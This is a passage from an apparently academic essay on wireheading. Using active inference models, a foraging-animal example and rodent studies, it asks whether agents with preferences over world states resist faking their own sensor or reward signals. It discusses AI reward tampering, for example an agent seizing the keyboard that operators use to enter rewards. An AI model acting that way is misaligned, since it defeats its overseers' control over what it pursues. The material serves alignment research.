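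Observation targets that the honest states can produce are also ambiguous once the drugged state exists. A preference of 0.85 for Full could come from wanting to be fed about 93 percent of the time and hungry for the rest. It could equally come from wanting to be drugged about 81 percent of the time, hungry for the rest and never fed. The observation preferences are identical in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from them which was intended.

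An agent that has only observation preferences never has to make this translation, so it can hold a target of 0.95 without contradiction. In an early version of the paper, Champion and colleagues said flatly that the agent could not have arbitrary preferences over observations, but the revised version applies the restriction where an agent needs preferences over states as well. The mismatch between the target and the noisy signal still affects behaviour, however. With a target of 0.95 for Full, an animal certain to be fed every day has an expected free energy of 0.346, nearly all of it ambiguity, and it can't do better without deceiving its senses. The drug lowers the figure to 0.051, so the animal would choose the drug over being fed.

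### The term that separates the two risks

Da Costa and colleagues replace risk over states with risk over observations by treating the extra term in risk over states as negligible. That term measures how far the agent's beliefs after each observation would be from those its target implies. They recommend the replacement mainly for agents that do not yet know their model or are still adding states to it.

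The earlier example of the animal whose undrugged signal is perfect shows how large the term is when an agent can tamper. The target must cover every hidden state, including the sensor state. Here the animal's target assigns probability 0.9 to being fed and, whether or not the animal is fed, splits evenly between an accurate and an altered sensor. The even split adds ln 2 to the state risk of both plans, so it favours neither. Passing the target through the likelihood gives a target probability of 0.95 for Full.

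| | Forage | Take the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 0.324 | 0.051 |
| Extra term | 0.523 | 2.944 |
| Risk over states | 0.847 | 2.996 |

Risk over observations favours the drug, while risk over states favours foraging. Champion and colleagues left open whether agents would behave differently under the two kinds of risk, and in this example they do. Nearly all of the drug's state risk comes from the extra term, because under the target a reading of Full would usually mean that the animal was fed, but the drugged animal reads Full and knows it is hungry. Treating the term as zero removes the whole penalty for tampering.

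The two risks coincide when the likelihood is lossless. A model that can represent a successful forgery never has a lossless likelihood, because a forged reading is by definition one that a state without forgery could also have produced. The approximation is therefore good for an agent with clear senses that it can't alter, but it fails when the agent can forge its own readings, which is when the choice between the two kinds of preference matters most.

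### What moving to states costs

If an agent's expected free energy is defined as risk over states plus ambiguity, the two forms built on observation preferences are only lower bounds on it and can't replace it. Making a lower bound small doesn't make the expected free energy small. For the drug, the table gives a lower bound of 0.051 and an expected free energy of 2.996.

The loss matters because researchers usually explain these agents' curiosity in terms of information gain and pragmatic value. The entropy form, as Champion and colleagues describe it, favors plans that keep options open by letting the agent reach a wide variety of states, but it doesn't require the agent to find out which state it is in.

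A state preference may therefore keep the animal foraging without keeping its gut signal accurate. Under a third plan, the animal forages and also takes the drug. Its chance of being fed is still 0.7, so its risk over the stomach is still 0.154. If the undrugged signal is right only nine times in ten, foraging without the drug also carries 0.325 nats of ambiguity, which the drug removes. The animal then prefers to forage with the drug, and would do so about 58 percent of the time if these were its only two plans. When it already knows that it has caught nothing, state preferences also give it no reason to refuse the drug, because it is hungry either way.

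Hibbard's agents don't behave like this, because they work out what they would do after each possible observation, so they would score fewer points later if they lost one. Standard active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, as Wei's naive agent does, and a reading has no practical use in a plan that won't change in response to it. Champion and colleagues mention a recursive version, called sophisticated inference, that searches over future observations as well as actions. An animal that planned this way would want tomorrow's gut reading to decide whether to forage, so it would have the reason Hibbard gives to keep the signal working. The protection he describes therefore requires this kind of planning as well as a goal about the world.

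A designer could instead make an unaltered sensor part of the goal. If the target gives an altered sensor a probability of only 0.01, taking the drug carries a penalty 4.6 nats higher than leaving the sensor alone, on good days and bad. This works for any tampering that the model represents as a sensor state, but not for a method that both the designer and the agent's model left out.

The remaining difficulty is specifying the goal, because the designer of an agent that learns its own model has to write the goal before the model exists. Hibbard proposes writing it as a description that the agent later matches to some structure in its learned model. In one example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and the description of John Smith might include a name, an address and photographs. The agent trains first and switches to this goal once its model predicts well enough. If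 the description matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. In Hibbard's first example, it would also fail if the world contained two unobserved variables where he had assumed one.

Hibbard accepts that the method can't work if the designer knows nothing about the agent's environment, but he replies that the alternatives don't work then either. If an environment provides a reward that accurately reflects what the agent should do, the designer already knows a great deal about that environment. He expects designers of agents that act in the physical world to know enough. Even then, the goal attaches to whatever part of the learned model fits the description, and Hibbard grants that the model has to be accurate, because a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

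## The objection that state preferences move the problem into the model

The animal that wanted to be fed refused the drug because its model predicted that the drug would leave its stomach empty. Its goal was about a hidden state, which is a variable in that model. State preferences therefore protect an agent only to the extent that its model is accurate and accounts for the ways its senses can mislead it.

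### An animal that cannot represent a false reading

Suppose the animal still wants to be fed with probability 0.9, but its model has only two hidden states, fed and hungry, and no sensor state. In the model, the gut signal reads Full when the animal is fed and Empty when it is hungry. The animal eats the drug by accident, and its gut reads Full. Only one state in its model can produce that reading, so it concludes with certainty that it is fed, although its stomach is empty.

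The animal also learns from the episode. A simple way to learn what its actions do is to count outcomes. Say it starts with one imaginary count each for "this plant feeds me" and "this plant leaves me hungry", and adds one to the first after each dose. Before the first dose, eating the plant has a risk over states of 0.511 nats, against 0.154 for foraging. The risk of eating the plant falls to 0.201 after one dose and 0.092 after two, which is below the risk of foraging, so the animal already prefers the drug. After many more doses it is sure that the drug feeds it, and the risk settles at ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats.

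An animal with preferences over its gut reading gives the drug the same score, because the likelihood in this model is lossless. This is true even though the model is wrong. The table shows the scores for each combination of preferences and model, with foraging at 0.154 in every case.

| The animal's preferences are over | Sensor state in its model? | What it believes after the drug | Score of the drug | Chance of taking it |
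|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gut reading | Yes | It is hungry | 0.105 | 51% |
| The gut reading | No | It is fed | 0.105 | 51% |
| Its stomach | Yes | It is hungry | 2.303 | 10% |
| Its stomach | No | It is fed | 0.105 | 51% |

The first and last animals behave alike, but only the first has an incentive to tamper. It knows that it is hungry and takes the drug for the reading it produces. The last mistakenly thinks it has found food, and evidence can correct that belief, but no evidence about the drug would change the first animal's mind.

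### What a second channel can reveal

Adding a sensor state to the model is necessary but does not correct the mistake by itself. The animal now has two explanations for what happens when it eats the plant. Either the plant feeds it, or the plant alters the signal and leaves it hungry. Both predict a reading of Full every time, so the gut signal never changes the odds the animal started with, however many doses it takes.

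It needs a second channel that the drug doesn't affect. Suppose the animal can also observe whether it feels strong or weak, and it feels strong with probability 0.9 when fed and 0.2 when hungry. A reading of "Full but weak" should then occur one time in ten if the plant feeds it, and eight times in ten if the plant only alters the signal. Each such reading favours the altered signal by 8 to 1, and three of them favour it by 512 to 1. A "Full and strong" reading favours feeding by 4.5 to 1, but a hungry animal gets one only one time in five. If the plant only alters the signal, each dose therefore multiplies the odds that the signal was altered by nearly four on average.

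In the next table, an animal at first puts the odds of an altered signal at 1 to 1,000, then has a run of weak days.

| "Full but weak" readings so far | Odds that the drug alters the signal | Drug's risk over the stomach | Drug's risk over the gut reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 8 to 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 64 to 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 512 to 1,000 | 0.209 | 0.105 |
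| 4 | 4,096 to 1,000 | 1.376 | 0.105 |

An animal with preferences over its stomach gives up the drug after the third weak day, when the drug's risk rises above 0.154, the risk of foraging. It is then only 34 percent sure that the signal is false, but that is enough because foraging leaves it hungry 30 percent of the time. The first two weak days slightly lower the drug's risk, because the target allows for hunger one day in ten and a little doubt brings the prediction closer to that. The last column stays constant, so an animal with preferences only over its gut reading can become certain that the signal is false and still prefer the drug.

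The second channel would not have helped without the sensor state. Suppose the animal's model lets the gut signal err at random one time in ten, but has no state in which the signal stays wrong. Each Full reading then favours being fed by 9 to 1, and each weak day favours being hungry by 8 to 1. Together they slightly favour being fed, and the occasional strong day adds much more evidence for it. The animal still ends up convinced that the drug feeds it, because its model treats every false reading as an independent error.

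The protection also depends on the drug not affecting the second channel, the animal's feeling of strength. If the drug is also a stimulant, the animal always feels strong after taking it. A fed animal feels strong nine times in ten, so each "Full and strong" reading favours the forgery by only 1.11 to 1, and about 60 readings would be needed to match the evidence from three weak days before. If the stimulant left the animal feeling weak one time in ten, as often as a fed animal does, the readings would provide no evidence.

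An agent can also be too suspicious. An animal that gave every new plant a 40 percent chance of being a drug would pass up nourishing plants, because foraging at its usual success rate would look better. A designer also can't write down a sensor state for every possible failure. Ten senses that can each be accurate or altered have 1,024 combinations, even without distinguishing the ways a sense could be altered.

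Improving an agent's model of its own senses therefore has opposite effects depending on its goal. An animal with preferences over its gut reading can use a better model to plan a new way of altering that reading, while an animal that wants to be fed can use the same model to recognise that altering the reading won't feed it. So a designer who isn't sure which kind of preference an agent has can't assume that a more accurate model will make it safer.

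### The cause or the signal

So far the animal's goal has clearly been about the contents of its stomach. But an agent that has to learn its goal from a signal may not know whether the goal is the signal itself or its distant cause. Both can be hidden states in the agent's model, because the condition of a nerve is a fact about the world, just as the contents of a stomach are. A preference over states therefore doesn't stop the agent from deceiving its senses if the state it prefers is the condition of the nerve.

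Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give a version of this objection for reinforcement learners. In their example, operators watch an agent and type in its rewards. The agent could model its reward as whatever number is typed at the keyboard, or as how satisfied the operators are. As long as the operators enter rewards honestly, both models fit the data equally well. Under the first model, the agent would get the most reward by taking over the keyboard.

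An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by trying this once to learn which model is right, then acting on the result. But the agent receives whatever number comes from the keyboard, so the experiment can only favour the first model. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) generalise the point in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. If people send a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". They add that their argument needs a few assumptions, including that the agent learns its goal and plans in an environment it does not know beforehand.

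In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses a thought experiment with no human operator to show that unreliable judges are not the cause of input tampering. A magic box displays a number from zero to one that always correctly measures how good the world is. The agent receives this number through a camera pointed at the box and software that reads the digits. Holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens would then raise the agent's reward without making the world better.

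*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with a longer causal chain. A person wants an apricot on a plate and presses a button when it appears, which sends the AI a percept (an input signal). The designers intended the AI to get the percept by supplying an apricot, but a capable AI could also change the connection between the button and the percept, or take control of the channel. The AI could have learned to want any link in this chain.

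Cohen and Hutter suggest that pessimism might help. Their agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, say 95 percent. It then picks the plan whose worst result among those models is best. If the model with satisfied operators is one of them, taking over the keyboard scores badly, so the agent leaves the keyboard alone.

The foraging animal shows how much this depends on the chosen share. Suppose the animal is unsure whether its goal is a full stomach or a reading of Full. If it averages the scores that the two goals give each plan, it takes the drug once it is about 98 percent sure that the goal is the reading. A 95 percent pessimist takes the drug sooner, because it drops the full-stomach interpretation once it is 95 percent sure. A 99 percent pessimist forages longer than either. Cohen and Hutter prove a safety result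 for their agent only in the limit where the share approaches one, and the result concerns unprecedented events in general. They call their argument about wireheading informal and say that, in the spirit of pessimism, people should take the worrying part more seriously than the reassuring part.

An active inference agent whose designer fixes its target by hand has a slightly different problem from this one, because it is not trying to work out what it should want. But the designer still has to connect the word "fed" to some variable in the agent's learned model. Hibbard's proposal to match a description against the learned model has the same weakness, since a careless description could fit both the stomach and the nerve that signals its state.

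*The Pointers Problem*, a post by John Wentworth, asks what such a variable refers to. Wentworth treats a person as an ideal Bayesian agent whose preferences are over latent variables, another name for hidden states. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, though they will never find out, and an illusion of the friend's happiness would not satisfy them. But people can also want things that their model is wrong about. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, nothing in the world would count as granting the wish.

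Wentworth concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" outside the model that defines them is a type error, the programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input. This seems to undercut state preferences, because a preference for being fed would then mean nothing apart from the animal's model of feeding. It also creates a problem for an AI that tries to help a person. The AI inherits the person's mistakes about the world if it uses the person's model, but the variables the person cares about may not exist in a better one.

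He gives an example of what goes wrong when an AI settles for the person's estimates. The AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves. Mass graves mostly appear in pictures through news coverage, so the AI learns to aim for worlds in which the killings go unreported. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions would be better, but only if the person could foresee their effects and had the concepts to describe them.

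Wentworth does not think the position is hopeless, because some latent variables, such as "tree", do correspond to something. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so examining one tells you about others, and even an alien with a very different model could find the pattern. "Fed" is more like "tree" than like "ghost". The gut reading is only one effect of a full stomach, which also predicts strength today, warmth tonight and survival next week. An animal whose model includes those connections has a goal that the drug fails to satisfy, and it could check whether the goal had been met. In the two-state model, being fed has no consequence except a reading of Full, so "fed" amounts to "whatever makes the gut read Full", which includes the drug.

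*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, another post from the same community, reaches a similar recommendation mathematically. It examines how an agent could learn to pursue a reward it can't observe directly, and finds that this learning fails when no experiment could reveal the reward. Alice can care about distant people because there are ways to find out how they are, but she couldn't learn to pursue the welfare of a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition made no difference to anything. The post therefore proposes attaching rewards to states that differ in their observable consequences, rather than to labels in a model.

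This helps with the drug that fakes both the gut reading and the feeling of strength. If the drug fakes nothing else, being drugged and being fed still have different consequences next week, so the preference has something to refer to even while the animal is deceived. The difference would mean nothing to the animal only if the forgery covered every consequence permanently.

### Preferences over one's own beliefs

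An agent with state preferences could also cheat through belief tampering, which means corrupting its beliefs instead of its senses, so that it feels certain it is fed no matter what its senses report. An example would be a pill that changes neither the stomach nor the gut signal but convinces whoever swallows it that they are fed.

Whether the animal takes the pill depends on what its target applies to. If the animal scores the plan by its present prediction about its stomach, the pill scores 2.303, because it predicts that it will be hungry. If it scores the plan by the belief it expects to hold afterwards, the pill scores 0.105, because it expects to be certain that it has been fed. The animal computes both scores from its own model, yet they lead to different choices. An agent can evaluate only what it represents, but it doesn't follow that it can only want to have certain representations.

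In ordinary planning the two predictions are hard to tell apart. An agent that expects to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule must expect its future belief, averaged over what it might observe, to equal its present one. If foraging succeeds seven times in ten, the animal expects to be 70 percent confident on average that it is fed. The two predictions differ only when the agent expects something to interfere with its updating, as the pill does. A designer who tests an agent only without such interference may therefore not notice that its goal is about its beliefs.

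Some researchers think that real minds do have goals of this kind. Hyland and Albarracin (*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, 2025) extend active inference to agents with preferences over their own beliefs. They assume that an agent's preferences cover its observations and beliefs, but never external states. They want to explain confirmation bias and similar habits, which they regard as a reasonable response to the drawbacks of changing one's mind. A politician who breaks with the party or a scientist who retracts a favourite hypothesis suffers for it, even when the new belief is true.

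Their agent chooses the belief Q(s) that maximises

U(Q) + α E( ln P(o|s) ) − λ KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s) )

The first term, called affective utility, measures how much the agent likes holding the belief. The second rewards beliefs that explain the observation, with a weight of α, and the third penalises moving away from the prior, with a weight of λ. If U is constant and both weights are 1, maximising the sum is the same as minimising variational free energy, so honest inference is a special case. If α is zero and λ approaches zero, the agent can believe whatever it likes. If λ is very large, its beliefs stay close to the prior whatever it observes.

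Suppose an agent thinks a state has a probability of 0.3 but would like to be sure of it, with U equal to the probability it assigns to that state. After evidence that favours neither side, an honest agent would stay at 0.3, but the formula moves this agent to 0.54 at λ = 1 and to 0.32 at λ = 10. A large penalty for changing beliefs therefore limits wishful thinking, but it also makes the agent slow to accept any evidence, including evidence it needs.

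Hyland and Albarracin ran small simulations of such agents. In one, an agent chose between evidence that supported the belief it wanted and evidence that contradicted that belief but required less revision. It chose the supporting evidence when λ was low and the contradicting evidence when λ was above a threshold. In another, two agents with the same prior saw the same evidence but wanted opposite conclusions, and their beliefs ended up far apart when λ or α was low. The simulations show that the formula can reproduce the general shape of human biases, but they do not test it against data from people. Hyland and Albarracin leave the full connection between motivated belief and action to future work.

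The foraging animal illustrates what that connection would involve. Suppose its gut signal is right nine times in ten, the animal initially thought it equally likely to be fed or hungry, and the signal reads Empty. Honest inference gives a 10 percent chance that it is fed. Staying at home then has a risk over states of 1.758, against 0.154 for foraging, and an animal that samples its plans stays home 17 percent of the time. Now suppose the animal enjoys believing that it is fed, with U equal to that probability, λ = 1 and α = 0.25. After the same reading, it believes there is a 61 percent chance that it is fed. The risk of staying home falls to 0.292, and it stays home 47 percent of the time. Its preferences are over its stomach and it scores its plans correctly, but its wishes have already distorted the belief it starts from.

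The same distortion appears in versions of active inference that write the agent's preferences into its generative model. If the animal uses its target, 0.9 for being fed, as its prior belief about its stomach, then after a reading of Empty it still gives itself a 50% chance of being fed. The preference distorts the belief even if the animal gets no separate pleasure from believing it is fed. Champion and colleagues propose keeping the target separate from the model, which removes this source of wishful thinking. This separation would not help the kind of agent Hyland and Albarracin describe, whose preference for a belief acts directly on its inference.

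### The evil demon

Each of these repairs depends on some evidence remaining reliable. In a thought experiment that goes back to Descartes, an evil demon controls everything a person senses. Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, argues that theories like active inference cannot rule out the demon because of the Markov blanket, the set of sensory and active states that separate an agent's internal states from the rest of the world. Given the states of the blanket, information about what lies beyond it would not help predict the internal states. So if a demon and an ordinary world produced the same activity at the blanket, the agent would form the same beliefs in either case.

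Some philosophers think action solves this, because an agent that moves around in the world does more than watch it. Hohwy considers this reply through a puzzle from Hans Reichenbach. An observer lives in a cube with translucent walls. Birds outside cast their reflections on one wall, and mirrors cast the same birds on another, so five birds produce ten reflections. Reichenbach thought the matching movements were evidence of a common cause outside. Elliott Sober objected that this assumes common causes are likelier than coincidences, and recommended intervening. If the observer can frighten the birds and both sets of reflections scatter, that is better evidence than the observer could get by only watching.

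The animal with two channels is in a similar position. Its gut reading and its strength normally rise and fall together because its stomach affects both, but the drug breaks that link. The animal can also test its strength, for instance by climbing a slope, instead of waiting to feel weak. Action can therefore help expose a drug, but Hohwy's point is that it can't expose the demon, because the results of an action also reach the agent through the blanket, and the demon would make the slope feel easy.

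Action limits what the demon can do. If the agent expects to feel its arm rise and sends the signals that normally raise it, the demon has to supply the right sensations or let the agent's prediction errors grow until the agent dies. The demon must therefore follow the agent, and the two begin to move together, like the pendulum clocks that Christiaan Huygens saw synchronize on a shared beam. Hohwy sets aside some demons, including one that happens to guess correctly every time and one that knows the laws of nature perfectly and controls the initial conditions.

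Hohwy concludes from this that the agent's internal states get their content from the relations between the things it models. If the names were removed from everything in the model about arms, friends and taxis, these relations would remain. For example, one kind of thing would still tend to go up when another kind is near, except when a third is present. The demon has to reproduce the same relations, so the agent's beliefs have the same content in both worlds, and in both it is right about much of the structure around it. It remains ignorant of other things, such as the demon's motives.

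If Hohwy is right, an agent's preference for being fed is a preference for whatever plays the role of being fed in its model. That weakens the evil demon objection to state preferences. If the demon permanently supplied everything that ordinarily goes with being fed, the agent would be getting what its preference is about, as far as the preference can be about anything. People who think real food matters in itself, whatever its effects, will disagree, and Wentworth's intuition that he wants the actual state and not his estimate of it seems to support them. But on both views the drug fails to satisfy the preference, because it plays only a small part of the role.

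There are also limits on what the demon can fake. Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, whose argument Hohwy discusses, point out that keeping a brain alive in a vat would require coupling it to something that worked much like a body. They take this to show that minds are not confined to brains. Hohwy replies that the sceptical problem remains, but he accepts that whatever keeps the agent alive must exist. A demon who kept the foraging animal alive indefinitely would therefore have to nourish it, and the reading of Full would then be true. The same reasoning does not protect a preference for friends, since an agent can survive for a long time with imaginary ones.

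Hohwy's argument is about whether an agent already inside a deception could discover it. An agent deciding whether to use a delusion box is still outside, and it will decline if its model is adequate and its goal is to be fed. It might never be able to discover the truth once inside, but that gives it no reason to enter.

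## Do animals and people settle for false signals?

Neuroscientists have built crude delusion boxes for rats and mice, which provide some evidence about how animals respond to forged signals. This evidence is easy to misread because a drug that makes the gut signal fullness will be taken both by an animal that wants the signal and by one that wants to be fed but cannot represent the signal as false. Experiments are most informative when they give the animal a second source of evidence and then forge that as well.

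### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds was learning to implant electrodes in rats at the Montreal Neurological Institute. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds's first electrode missed the midbrain and ended up in the forebrain. When Olds stimulated the rat in one corner of a table top, it kept going back to that corner. Olds and Peter Milner, the graduate student teaching him, then put rats in a box where pressing a bar delivered the stimulation, and published the results in 1954.

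Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports how often rats pressed a pedal that sent current into their brains. With the current off, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it stood on the pedal whenever it looked out of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With the current on, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and the best electrode sites produced up to 7,000 presses an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed an electrified grid to get from one lever to the next. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. The effect was weaker at some sites. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed 1,000 times whether it had an hour or a whole day.

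These rats worked hard for a false signal, but a well-fed rat loses little by pressing a pedal. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, tested rats that had more to lose. The animals were short of food and had limited time to press for either food or brain stimulation, and they chose stimulation.

Such studies gave rise to the belief that a rat will starve itself for the current. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports an experiment that its team regarded as a clear refutation. Rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks. They lost some weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose. These rats did not have to press for the current, however, so getting it took no time away from eating. The experiment shows that the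 current itself doesn't stop a rat from feeding, but not what a rat would do if it had to choose between food and the current.

*Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) presents a more serious challenge. When stimulation was the only reward available, rats worked for it more readily and consistently than other rats worked for sugar pellets. But when rats could choose between the two, they either preferred the sugar or showed no preference. The appeal of stimulation therefore depends on the choice the rat faces, and Routtenberg and Lindy's result doesn't establish that rats always choose stimulation over food.

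It is also unclear what false signal the current produces. If it made the gut seem full, it should stop a rat from eating. But *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that stimulation at some sites made rats eat, and that every rat that ate in response to the current also stimulated itself at a high rate. Food deprivation often raised that rate further. The current therefore seems closer to a false reward, like the number 1 that Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker writes for itself, than to a false meal. Eating and self-stimulation may not come from the same cells. *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, which used light instead of current, found that rats that ate more under stimulation did not reliably seek it more (the correlation was 0.29 and not statistically significant).

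None of this shows that a rat understands what the pedal does. Evolution never exposed rats to electrodes, so a rat that wanted real benefits might take the reward signal as evidence that it was getting them. But Routtenberg and Lindy's rats were hungry, and the current gave them no food. If their hunger signals were working, then accurate signals from the body were not enough to make them eat, which counts against the strongest version of the fixed-prior defence.

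### Sweeteners, sugar and the gut

Food allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can fake the taste without affecting the gut, or remove the taste and see what the gut detects. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues removed the taste in a 2008 experiment described in Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*. Their mice lacked a working receptor essential for tasting sweetness, and at first they drank no more sugar water than plain water. After six days of alternating access to the two, they drank significantly more of the sugar water. In the same procedure with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, these mice developed no preference, although normal mice did. Sugar also raised dopamine levels in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in the mice that could not taste sweetness, but sucralose did not. These mice must therefore have detected the sugar after swallowing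 it, through some route other than the tongue. All the animals were short of food and water, which may have strengthened the effect.

*The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of whether this channel lets mice tell sugar from a sweetener. The mice had one bottle of glucose and one of the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations they initially found equally attractive. Within 48 hours they were drinking almost entirely from the glucose bottle, and mice that couldn't taste sweetness made the same switch. The signal travels along the vagus nerve to the brainstem. When the team silenced the brainstem neurons that respond to sugar, mice still preferred sweet drinks to water but kept drinking as much sweetener as sugar. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports a similar switch from sweetener to a fat emulsion.

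Tan and colleagues also offered the mice MDG, a sugar that resembles glucose but that the body can't metabolise. The mice came to prefer it to the sweetener, just as they had come to prefer glucose. Fructose and mannose, which do contain calories, produced no such preference. The preference depends on SGLT-1, a protein in the gut wall that transports glucose and appears to act as its sensor. The mice therefore seem to prefer whatever activates this sensor, whether or not it nourishes them.

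| Drink | Does it act on the glucose sensor? | Does it supply energy? | Do mice come to prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDG | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fructose or mannose | No | Yes | No |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | No |

The mice choose according to their glucose sensor, not the energy they get. They give up the sweetener, which fools only the tongue, for MDG, which also fools the gut. This is the clearest support in this literature for preferences over signals, but it does not prove that the signal is the goal. A mouse that wanted nourishment and assumed that its glucose sensor was always right would make the same choice. A 48-hour test also does not show whether the mice would give up MDG after weeks without energy from it.

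Experimenters can also fake the signal in the brain. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes earlier work in which mice preferred sucralose to real sugar only when experimenters paired the sucralose with light that activated the mice's dopamine neurons. The light replaced the signal the gut would normally send. In the paper's own final experiment, researchers removed a group of hypothalamic neurons from mice that couldn't taste sweetness. Mice with these neurons went 70 to 79 percent of the time to the side where they had previously received sugar, while mice without them did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

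Hunger seems harder to fool than the preference for sugar. In *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity*, Su, Alhadeff and Betley (2017) recorded neurons in the hypothalamus that are very active when an animal is hungry and quieten when it eats. According to Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System*, the sight and smell of an unfamiliar, calorie-free strawberry gel had no effect on these neurons in hungry mice. Eating it quietened them for only about 200 seconds, and the effect shrank with repetition. A gel with the same flavour and calories kept them quiet, and after a single meal of it they began to quieten in anticipation. In mice that ate the gel with calories first, the neurons also quietened in anticipation of the calorie-free gel, but started firing again after about 200 seconds. Nutrients sent directly into the stomach quietened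 the neurons too, and more calories had a larger effect.

The gut acts here as the second channel that the argument about redundant channels requires. Its signals conflict with the flavour within minutes, and the mouse stops treating the flavour as evidence of food. But the team could fool this channel too. Three hormones that the gut normally releases during digestion quietened the neurons without any food, and low doses of all three worked well together. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports a similar effect in mice from drugs that imitate gut hormones.

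Such a drug falsely signals that the person has eaten, and Betley suggested that the approach could help people who overeat. Someone who takes one for this reason alters a signal from their own gut to change the condition of their body. Tampering with a signal therefore doesn't prove that a person wants only the signal. A person with preferences over states may tamper with one signal because the accurate signal leads them to do things they don't want to do.

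Rats don't work much for food that bypasses the mouth, which suggests they care about more than being fed. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reviews experiments in which rats could press a bar to send nutrients directly into their stomachs. In some studies they didn't press at all, and in the more successful ones they earned only about 30 percent of their usual calories. They did learn to press when a mouthful of saccharin came with the nutrients, but the sweet taste alone wasn't enough. Similarly, according to *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, patients on feeding tubes report that they need to chew food to satisfy their hunger completely, even if they never swallow it.

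A preference over several signals at once, including those from taste and the gut, explains these results more easily than a single preference for being fed. Alternatively, the rats may have wanted to be fed but not connected the bar with a change that came slowly and without taste. This explanation is less convincing for the patients, who know that the tube feeds them.

### What the models of addiction treat as broken

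A drug user seems to face the same choice as the foraging animal, but models of addiction differ on what goes wrong. *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) argues that people with addictions may reason perfectly well from mistaken prior beliefs in their model of the world.

Their example is a game that involves no drug. A player receives a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and can accept it or wait for one of 80 pence. While the player waits, the small offer may disappear, leaving the player with nothing. As the wait goes on, this becomes more likely and the high offer becomes less likely to arrive. The two beliefs that matter most are the player's precision, or confidence that a chosen plan will succeed, and the hazard rate, the player's estimate of how quickly the small offer will disappear. Simulated players with low precision behaved more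 erratically and accepted too early, while those who underestimated the hazard waited too long. Schwartenbeck and colleagues predict that people with addictions have both faults, which would make them impulsive and too willing to take risks.

They had fitted this model to the choices of participants in an earlier brain-imaging experiment, which linked precision to activity in the dopamine-producing midbrain. Their results on addiction, however, are simulations with no patient data. They also cite a mathematical result that any behaviour some loss function can describe is also optimal inference under some set of prior beliefs. A researcher can therefore always find priors that reproduce addictive choices, and needs further evidence that patients hold them.

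In the foraging example, such faults could change what the animal does. The agent multiplies the differences in expected free energy between plans by its precision before turning them into probabilities. An animal that prefers being fed, and knows that the drug won't feed it, takes the drug 10 percent of the time at a precision of 1 and 25 percent of the time at half that precision. Its goal and its model of the drug are still sound, but it no longer acts on them reliably. A mistaken estimate of how often foraging succeeds can also matter, but in this example only for an animal that wants the reading, because that animal takes the drug when it expects foraging to fail too often.

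*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati et al., 2017) proposes a model in which the preference itself changes. The model, which comes from reinforcement learning, defines reward as movement of the body's internal state towards a preferred level, or setpoint. In the model, cocaine is rewarding because it quickly moves that state towards the setpoint, but long use slowly shifts the setpoint, so the animal needs more of the drug to reach it. The simulations reproduce the way rats increase their intake of cocaine, and Keramati and colleagues tested further predictions on rats that could give themselves the drug. If they are right, a drug can change a setpoint that evolution gave the animal and that ordinary experience doesn't revise, so a defence that relies on fixed priors has to assume that drugs can't change them.

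Miller, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020), in *Embodying addiction*, come closest to treating the drug as a falsified signal. In their account, a person's feelings track how quickly they are reducing their prediction errors, and these feelings help set the precision of their predictions. Addiction results when the estimate of precision goes wrong. On this reading, the drug creates a false feeling that things are going better than expected, so the user learns to trust whatever led to it. They describe addiction as a breakdown in the relationship between a person and their environment, rather than a disease of the brain alone. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not fit a model to data.

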